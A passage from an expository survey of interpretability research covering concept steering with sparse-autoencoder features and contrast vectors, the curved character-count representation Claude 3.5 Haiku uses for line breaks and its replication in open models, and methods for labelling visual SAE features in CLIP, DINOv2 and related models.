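Templeton's team ran a small comparison between steering with features and steering with vectors computed from a few examples. They chose seven features for which steering had worked. For each one, they took one or two examples with the concept and without it, and subtracted the average activation on the second group from the average on the first. The resulting vector steered the model about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in the other five. The researchers had tuned its strength by hand, and they warn that with more examples such vectors might match or beat sparse autoencoder features. They think the main advantage of an autoencoder is that it can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

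AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared the methods on a larger scale, using Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting the model to include a concept worked best, followed by finetuning, and SAE features were not competitive. SAE features also did poorly at detecting concepts, where the difference between two averages was among the best methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how the benchmark scores steering. The model answers ordinary instructions while the experimenters push it towards a concept. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The total is the harmonic mean of these three scores, 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any of them is zero. It depends on how strongly the experimenters push the model.

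| Push | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Extreme | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The benchmark measures whether a model brings in the concept and otherwise behaves normally, which Templeton's team was not trying to achieve. A model that answered every request by talking about itself as a bridge would score close to zero.

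Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They thought the SAE features in AxBench had performed badly because of their labels, which were written by language models and taken from the public website Neuronpedia. They made new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and treated a share above a threshold as a prediction of the tag. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and used the 50 best feature-tag matches. They then steered the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at layers 17 and 32, with 20 settings for each feature.

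With tags from several of the forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better. The paper's full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. That may be true of the methods that add a vector, since AxBench scored those below finetuning, but it is not true of prompting, the simplest baseline. On the concept score alone, the gap between the features and prompting mostly closed. The features did bring in the topic named by their label, but they lost points on other measures. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model. They doubt that it is useful in products but think it is valuable for checking labels.

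Part of the improvement between the two studies probably comes from easier concepts, because scores for prompting also rose with the new labels, and "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the descriptions on Neuronpedia. The new study also picked the best matches, whereas someone who needs to steer towards a given concept has to use whatever feature the dictionary has for it. Better selection did help, since the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also credit their choice of a separate strength for each feature, but AxBench had already tuned the strength for each concept, so this probably explains less than they suggest. Sparsity mattered little, since dictionaries with more active features per token steered about as well. The judge may have scored both methods too low, because it sometimes gave an answer zero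 for the concept when the answer was clearly about it.

### Vectors from contrasted prompts

A researcher who knows which concept to look for can find it without a dictionary, using a method that learns one vector per layer from labelled prompts. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a later version appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026. UC San Diego's account, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, reports that finding and using the vectors for a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples.

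Half of the prompts contain an instruction that brings up the concept. For a fear of marriage, these prompts tell the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage, then ask its opinion of a general statement, such as one about money and happiness. The other half ask for an opinion without the instruction. Because only the first half tell the model to play a role, a vector that separates the two halves may partly represent role-playing as well as fear of marriage.

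The vector comes from a Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that repeats two steps. It first trains a predictor that estimates whether an activation vector z comes from a prompt with the concept, by comparing z with the training examples. The similarity between z and an example x is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards that distance. At the start, all directions count equally. The second step computes the predictor's gradient g at every training example, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest, and replaces M with the average of ggᵀ.

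With two neurons and two training examples whose gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average of ggᵀ is a matrix M with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, a squared difference along the first neuron counts nine times as much as one along the second, so the predictor depends mostly on the first neuron. After a few rounds, the method takes M's top eigenvector, the direction with the largest value, which here is the first neuron. Even a nonlinear predictor can therefore yield a single direction. To steer, the researchers add a multiple of each layer's vector to the activations at every layer and token, whereas Templeton's team clamped one feature at one layer.

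The extra complexity did not always improve accuracy much. The 2025 paper compares the vectors as detectors of invented facts in text, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On one test, the Recursive Feature Machine was right in 93.8% of cases and logistic regression, a linear method, in 93.5%. On another, the figures were 68.4% and 61.4%.

The *Science* study used 512 concepts of five kinds for steering. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists examples of each, including a fear of buttons, a love of Boston, the persona of Ada Lovelace, an expert on the Middle Ages and a boastful mood. The researchers found newer and larger open models easier to steer, but couldn't test closed ones such as Claude. They also showed that their vectors, like some of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, can change behaviour that safety training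 targets.

How many concepts a model seems to contain depends on small choices in the method. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Radhakrishnan had also worked on the *Science* paper, which used the activations at the token that closes the short header before the model's reply. The three researchers tried other tokens and measured the share of concepts towards which they could steer the model.

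| Kind of concept | Marker that opens the header | Marker that closes it (*Science*) | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Moving to a token two places earlier raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75% but lowered the rate for moods. Because no fixed token was best for every kind of concept, Davarmanesh's team picked, at each layer, the token that paid the most attention to the instruction. They also used the amount of that attention as the training label, in place of a yes-or-no label, and steered only the layers where it was significantly high. Together, the three changes raised the share of concepts that could be steered to about 95%. The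 model already represented hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer, so one failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for the concept.

These percentages are not comparable with AxBench's scores. They count successful concepts, while AxBench averages a score that also penalises badly followed instructions. They also come from a different model and mostly cover moods and personalities instead of topics. Davarmanesh and colleagues compare the Recursive Feature Machine with four other ways of getting a vector from contrasted prompts, but not with SAE features.

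The studies also disagree about prompting. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the new method can bring out concepts in ways that prompts cannot, while in AxBench prompts beat every kind of steering. This is partly because models are trained to follow requests like mentioning baseball in a poem, and Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison somewhat unfair for that reason. Steering vectors are more useful when a model resists an instruction or follows it only weakly, and a benchmark made of ordinary requests contains few such cases.

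## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text

A single direction with a variable strength seems enough to represent how much a text is about a bridge. It less easily represents quantities with many possible values, such as a date or the length of a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how a language model represents such a quantity. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, determines where to break lines in text of fixed width.

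Emails, source code, scanned articles and court rulings often have a maximum number of characters per line. If the next word would exceed the limit, a newline character ends the line and the word starts the next one. Someone typing can see the margin, but a language model receives only token codes, which don't indicate how many letters a token has or where the line ends.

Suppose a line's limit is 40 characters, the current line has 34, and the next word has 8 letters. With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 34 + 1 + 8 = 43 characters, so the model should predict a newline. A five-letter word would bring it to exactly 40 and fit. The model therefore needs the current count, the limit, the difference between them and the length of a word it has not yet written.

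Claude 3.5 Haiku also has to infer the limit from earlier lines. The researchers' example is the start of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The first line has 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the limit is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, and the next word, "a", would have brought it to 42, so the limit is 40 or 41. In tests on prose wrapped at every width from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

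### Adding up token lengths

In a transformer, only attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head spreads weights that add up to 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted average of what it reads there to the residual stream. The stream's initial values at each token reflect the token's length, among other things. But the length of a line is the sum of its tokens' lengths, which a head's weighted average does not directly give.

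The attention heads in Haiku's first layer use the newline before the current line to help estimate how many characters the line has so far. One head puts nearly all its weight on that newline for the first four tokens or so, then spreads the weight over roughly the last four to eight tokens, so where the weight goes depends on how long the line is. Tokens average about four characters, so weight on the newline shifts the estimated count towards 4 × 4 = 16. If no weight is left on the newline, the line must have at least 4 + 8 = 12 tokens (taking eight as the head's reach), and the head shifts the estimate towards 12 × 4 = 48. It then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

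Other heads switch away from the newline at different points, so their combined estimate is much finer. The sum of five first-layer heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning that it explains 93% of the variation in the count. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues ignored the neurons in this part of the analysis because attention had four times as much effect on the count.

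### Ten features along a curve

The researchers extracted 10 million features with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of these features respond to the number of characters in the current line, each over its own range. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Because the ranges overlap, about two features are active at most counts, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either feature alone. In a simplified case, suppose one feature's activation falls evenly from 1 at 45 characters to 0 at 55, while its neighbour's rises from 0 to 1. Activations of 0.7 and 0.3 then correspond to 48 characters.

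Place cells in mammals' brains work similarly. Each fires when the animal is in a particular area, and together the areas cover the space. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors divide up orientation in the same way. Haiku's ranges also widen as the count rises, which is typical of how animal brains represent numbers.

To see what the ten features were dividing up, Gurnee's team averaged the residual stream in an early layer at each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the 150 averages. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation. In these six dimensions the averages form one twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. The curve is a feature manifold because position along it varies continuously with the count. The ten features alone reconstruct almost the same curve, with slight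 kinks near the features' own directions.

A linear probe alone would not have revealed that the model represents the character count along a curve. The probe predicts the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, but this requires only that the representation rise steadily in one direction, and a curve can do that while bending in all the others.

The team checked in two ways that the model uses the curve. First, they set the six-dimensional part of the stream to zero in one early layer. This made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline but had little effect elsewhere. They then changed the count itself in a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line ends with "also called". The line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they replaced the average activation for the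 true count with the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is a more specific test than clamping a feature to ten times its maximum, because the model produces the new activation by itself on lines of a different length.

### Comparing the count with the width

Newline tokens have their own features for the width of the line they end. To find how much room is left, the model has to compare that width, stored at an earlier token, with the count at the current token, and attention heads also do this. A head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, and gives more weight to keys that point in the same direction as the query.

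In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and for the equal line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The weights of certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves formed by the two sets of directions so that they line up, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The match is closest when the count is slightly below the width, so these heads attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. The researchers found almost no such structure in a random head from the same layer.

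A head can make this comparison because the count and the width lie on a circle, where it can compare their angles. If the model stored them as plain numbers along one direction, a head could only multiply them. The table shows an invented head for which each character is 2 degrees. The head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, so the match is best with five characters left.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Count × width | Match on the circle |
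|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 40 | 6 | 1,360 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 400 | 0.64 |
| 34 | 120 | 86 | 4,080 | −0.95 |
| 114 | 120 | 6 | 13,680 | 1.00 |

The product is larger for a line with 86 characters left than for one with 6 left, so no threshold on the product could detect a nearly full line. The match on the circle depends only on the number of characters left, so the same head works for any width.

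A single boundary head estimates the remaining space only coarsely; one, for instance, produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses about three such heads in the same layer with different offsets, and each is most informative over a different range. Their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which all the distances are evenly spaced. Later features respond to particular distances from the line limit, much as boundary cells in animals fire at a set distance from a wall. Removing the two dimensions again mainly affected newline prediction, and changing the distance represented on the curve changed the model's decision about whether to break the line.

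### Why the curve ripples

Representing the count as a single number would also make large counts hard to tell apart. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the point for 150 would have to lie 150 times as far from zero as the point for 1. The rescaling before each layer would then remove most of the difference between neighbouring large counts.

The curve of character counts uses six dimensions and keeps neighbouring counts close together. Giving each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others, would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 41 as different from 42 as from 141, so a small error in the estimate would be as harmful as a large one.

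Six dimensions work better than the two of a circle because they allow sharper turns. In the table above, the match is still 0.64 with 30 characters left. Adding a second circle that turns twice as fast makes the match fall more quickly. The next table compares one circle with a five-number code that combines a constant and both circles, with each circle weighted twice as much as the constant.

| Characters apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
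|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Constant and two circles | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The five-number code separates nearby counts better, but the similarity between counts rises again when they are far apart. The researchers call this ringing, and they found it in Haiku's average activations, in their probes and in the directions of the ten features. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the rest. Ringing thus seems to result from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions. Gorton had already seen it in the curve features of InceptionV1. It does little harm in Haiku because attention strongly favours the best match.

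### Whether the next word fits

Late in the model, some features promote a newline, activating only if the likely next word is too long for the space left. In the aluminum passage, the most influential of them gets its two largest inputs from a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for being near the line-length limit. Other features suppress the newline when the word would just fit.

The geometry is simpler here. The number of characters left, i, and the length of the next token, j, lie in subspaces almost at right angles to each other, so they act nearly like a pair of coordinates in the residual stream. In the example with 6 characters left and a word that needs 9, the difference is 6 − 9 = −3, and the model should break the line. A flat boundary separates the pairs with a negative difference from the rest, so a single weighted sum is enough to tell them apart. Both quantities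 are at the same token, so the model doesn't have to compare them through attention, and they cover a much smaller range.

On real text, this boundary predicted whether a newline came next with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the error comes from errors in the model's prediction of the next word. The account doesn't cover words made of several tokens, and the researchers don't know how the model combines earlier lines of different lengths into one estimate of the limit.

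### Visual illusions

If the account of the counting heads is right, drawing their attention away from the newline should disrupt the count. When the researchers examined the heads on a wider range of text, they found that some attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline. This string is a marker in listings of code changes, where it might make sense to start the line count after the marker.

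Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which previously had a probability of 0.79. The heads now gave some of their attention weight to the inserted string. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those, such as "||", ">>" and "}}", were also associated with code. Strings that drew more weight from the heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, though not always. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

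This goes further than the activation swaps, because the description of the mechanism made it possible to find ordinary text that makes the model fail. It would have been hard to guess from the feature labels alone that "@@" affects line breaks.

### The same curve in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Haiku's activations, so other groups have looked for the mechanism in models with public weights. Sinii and Balagansky tested several model families on text wrapped at 150 characters in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). They measured accuracy as the share of line ends at which the model's top prediction contained a newline.

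| Model | Accuracy on newlines | Best layer for a probe | R² of the probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 models | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The figures for GPT-2's probe come from a single model. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, because the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models saw different amounts of wrapped text in training.

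Activations in the better models also form a helix, but they differ from Haiku's in where the count is easiest to read and in how many dimensions it takes up. The count was easiest to read between layers 3 and 18, never in the first two, and three dimensions held most of the variation, compared with six in Haiku. Some of this may come from the test, which used a single line width of 150 characters. The characters already on the line and those left always add up to 150, so the test cannot show which of the two a model is tracking. In the analysis by T-Tech, the company where the two work, the helix made one full turn in about 155 characters for several models, which is close to the line width and may partly reflect it.

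The T-Tech study measured activations without changing them. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 8B. They also found a helix at layer 5, with three dimensions capturing 96.8% of the variance. Removing these dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

Researchers then trained a small set of extra weights to bring the model's activations closer to an ideal helix, without any signal about the right output. After training, the model's line breaks missed the limit by an average of 7.3 characters, down from 13.5. Ordinary finetuning on the newlines reduced the error to 4.6.

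The model uses the helix, but a cleaner helix alone doesn't fix its errors. Training on the geometry raised the fit to the ideal helix from an R² of 0.69 to 0.93, while ordinary finetuning raised it only to 0.73. Ordinary finetuning nevertheless gave better line breaks. When Todd's team copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the gain therefore came from changes outside the helix's three dimensions.

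The mechanism isn't specific to line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 tracked how much of the sentence was left, each strongest at a different stage. The same heads compared lengths in prompts that contained several random strings of equal length. The model stored each string's length at the mark that closed it. When they replaced the activations at those marks with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would be shorter too.

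The stored lengths and the current positions form two curves that these heads align, with the same ringing as in Haiku. The team then searched ordinary text for passages where the heads' output was strong. They found the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cells of text tables, and 64-character codes that identify files. They picked the interesting cases by hand, so the list shows variety but not how often the model uses the heads this way. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this reproduction is less independent than the others.

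### Groups of features on curved shapes

The ten count features are all directions, so Haiku's count is consistent with the view that features are directions. Gurnee and colleagues think the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The ten activations describe the count completely, apart from reconstruction error. But describing the computation with separate features requires many interactions between feature families, while describing it with the curve requires one rotation. The researchers call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

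The researchers also needed the features to find the curve. Their earlier attempt with probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. Even with the features, they found it hard to tell dozens of newline-related ones apart by reading examples, and could identify their roles only by using artificial text with known widths. Sinii and Balagansky found features in Llama and Gemma whose activation peaks at a certain position in the line, but the published automatic labels often missed this.

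In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied more generally how SAE features cover curved shapes. They distinguish three outcomes, illustrated here with the days of the week. In compact capture, the same few features are active for every day, and their activation strengths work as coordinates. In shattering, each day has its own feature. In dilution, a larger number of features overlap, each covering part of the week, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

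The number of features allowed to be active at once determined how autoencoders represented known circles, spheres, helices and other shapes in artificial data. Compact capture worked best with about four active features. The group then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and all of them diluted the shapes. For calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

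A label for one such feature can be correct without revealing the structure that the feature helps represent. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder needs 23 features to rebuild this curve, and their labels, such as words beginning with "Port", names of parties in legal opinions and human evolutionary history, don't suggest rhyme.

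Curvature also affects steering. If the days form a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in the same Llama model. Along the curve, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some cases unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. Experiments on months, letters and ages gave similar results. This may explain some failures of steering with single features, but these tasks have a short list of ordered answers, and it is less clear what curve a concept like the fear of marriage would lie on.

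Bhalla's group thinks that curves could also explain why autoencoders trained from different seeds find different features, much as the shared plane did in the artificial data of Gerasimov's group. Haiku's character count is an exception, because dictionaries of different sizes divided it into very similar ranges that widened in the same way. Bricken's team had worried that an autoencoder might divide such a curve ever more finely. That didn't happen here, perhaps because the start of the line gives the first range a fixed position. Some splitting did occur, as three features cover the range from about 20 to 45 characters and differ in how they respond to the width of the line.

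A researcher who knows to study line length can vary it and look for a curve. To find unknown curves, Bhalla and colleagues group SAE features by how they fire. Features that divide up one shape tend either to fire together or to exclude each other, and a statistical model from physics can separate these links from chance overlaps. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, this method grouped the features correctly, but comparing the cosines of their directions did not. Applied to Llama without labels, it recovered the known shapes for colour and temperature and found an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

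## Visual features in CLIP and DINOv2

A vision transformer applies the transformer design to images, making its tokens from pixels rather than from a list of token codes. A common version cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Most versions also include a class token, an extra vector that isn't tied to any patch and gathers information about the whole image.

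An early neuron in InceptionV1 receives input from only a small window of the image, whereas attention in a vision transformer lets each patch receive information from the whole image from the first layer. Suppose each patch vector has two numbers, one for cat and one for wall, so that a cat patch is (4, 0) and a wall patch is (0, 4). If an attention head at the wall patch puts a weight of 0.75 on the cat patch and 0.25 on the wall patch, it adds (3, 1) to the wall patch's vector, which becomes (3, 5). A cat detector that subtracts a threshold of 2 from the first number now outputs 1 at the wall patch, even though that patch contains no cat.

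The amount of this mixing depends on how the network was trained. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions. Four photographs and four captions can be paired in 16 ways, and training raises the similarity of the four correct pairs and lowers that of the other twelve. The comparison uses only one vector for the whole image, so training does little to keep information about a cat at the cat's position. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from images alone. Its training adjusts the network so that small and large crops of the same image give matching outputs.

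### What sparse autoencoders find

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 units on patch vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German team uniforms and Oktoberfest. A third responds to crashed cars, crashed planes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal. The pictures in each group look quite different, but their captions probably share words, which may be how CLIP learned to group them.

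The researchers found no comparable country features in DINOv2. The closest match to the Brazil feature fired on Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. This is only moderate evidence that DINOv2 lacks such a feature, since different training runs of an autoencoder on the same language model also find partly different features. Earlier researchers had listed depth and perspective features as unique to DINOv2. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026) later found what appear to be both in SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from images and text, though they call this finding anecdotal.

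Other features are less abstract. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found CLIP features for blond hair, for land and water backgrounds and for pictures that contain writing, while the individual neurons they examined responded to mixtures of concepts. In DINOv2, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) identified features that cover families of ImageNet categories. Classifiers trained on DINOv2's sparse autoencoder features from ordinary photographs also worked on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects.

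Korznikov and colleagues extended their comparison with random autoencoders to CLIP, examining photographs at several activation levels for each feature. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. A few coherent examples are therefore weak evidence about a whole dictionary.

### Where in the image a feature fires

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared localisation in models that describe pictures. In such a model, a vision transformer produces patch vectors, a learned matrix called a projector converts them into vectors that a language model can process, and the language model generates the text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the language model's text activations. For each picture, they took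 the most active features whose labels named an object in it, and checked whether the patch that activated each feature most lay inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object.

With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the language model, the patch was inside the box in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA, a third vision model, and 20.1% for CLIP. If a box covers a fifth of the picture, a random patch would fall inside it 20% of the time, so CLIP's result may be little better than chance. The scores reflect the vision model, projector and language model together. CLIP did better with larger language models, but DINOv2 remained well ahead in every combination.

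Even when a feature fires in the right place, that patch may not be what causes it to fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of CLIP features back to the parts of the image that caused them, which often differed from the patches with the highest activation. One feature for a roaring face, for example, needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Inserting the patches their method picked into an image restored a feature's activation better than inserting the patches where it had been highest.

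### Why top-activating images mislead

Researchers usually label a visual feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Labelled this way, the curve detector 3b:379 would have looked like a clock detector. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes a feature, found in an image network for recognising aircraft, whose strongest examples mostly show rear landing gear, always on a Boeing 737. These images alone cannot show whether the feature detects landing gear in general, the 737's landing gear or the 737 itself.

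Highlighting the patches where a feature is active doesn't settle what the feature represents, because several properties can occupy the same patch. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that fire on almost the same regions of almost the same bird photographs, though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

Labels can also be wrong when a feature responds to the background. Ferrando's group describes a feature that a language model labelled "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" based on the images that activated it most. The feature seems to represent the branches, but ImageNet contains many photographs of birds on branches.

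### Labels from a blank white image

In March 2026, Ferrando's group published a method for describing SAE features without a collection of photographs. The researchers give a vision-language model a plain white image and steer its vision transformer by adding one feature's direction at every patch. They then ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. Since the image is blank, the description should come from the added direction. The method takes one short run per feature. The group tested it on the vision transformers inside Gemma 3, which uses SigLIP, and InternVL3, with 8,192 SAE features for each layer.

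To test a feature's label, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures from the label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
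|---|---|---|---|
| White image with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top five images, active patches highlighted | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Top five images with the feature added | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

The blank image alone gave worse labels than the photographs, but adding the feature while the model processed the photographs gave the best labels. On a sample of 1,000 features, random directions of the same length scored 0.44, against 0.69 for the real features, so the labels depend on the feature. The labels also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

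The language model can still add content of its own. When the researchers showed the largest Gemma 3 model the white image with no feature added, it described a stylised bird in flight. The two smaller versions correctly described a blank space.

Ferrando and colleagues also examined the 300 features on which the two basic methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. In Gemma 3, the white image produced a background label and the highlighted photographs produced an animal label for 47.7% of these features. When the researchers masked the inactive patches instead of highlighting the active ones, the share fell to 7.7%, so much of this error comes from the labelling model seeing what surrounds the active region. But masked photographs scored lower than highlighted ones in the test with generated pictures (0.723 against 0.791 for Gemma 3's middle layer), perhaps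 because some of the context helps.

### Labels from reconstructed images

In November 2026, Gu's group published a method that shows the effect of a feature as a picture, so a language model does not have to describe it. The researchers clamp the feature, as Templeton's team did in Claude 3 Sonnet, by multiplying its activation in a photograph by a chosen factor. They edit only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four. A separate network then turns the patch vectors back into an image.

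The images that activated one bird feature most strongly suggested that it might detect pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Raising the feature's activation made the tail a brighter white in the reconstructions, which favours the first explanation. However, the network that generates the reconstructions may also add any other marking that usually appears with white tails.

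Gu's group tested the method on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, newer versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of 1,000 features per dataset, they chose five pairs of photographs that the vision model represents similarly but that activate the feature very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, received different kinds of evidence about the feature and had to choose the photograph in each pair that activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives its accuracy for DINOv3 on photographs of birds (the NABirds collection), cars and ImageNet's mixed categories.

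| Evidence about the feature | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The same model had written the descriptions from the strongest examples, so the gap between the first two rows shows how much information is lost in a written description. Examples of weak activation, which took almost no effort to collect, helped more than reconstructions. On birds they added 6.7 percentage points, and reconstructions then added another 1.8. Adding reconstructions to the strongest and weakest examples improved results in every combination of model and dataset except DINOv3 on ImageNet, or seven of the eight. Even with all the evidence,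 GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Tests against human annotations

Some photograph collections have labels for every image, so researchers can check features against concepts people have already marked. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used CUB, which contains bird photographs labeled with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes labeled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 units, on the whole-image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2.

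Their first measure asks whether a feature fires on exactly the photographs that have a given attribute. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the feature's responses that are correct (precision) with the share of relevant photographs it catches (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

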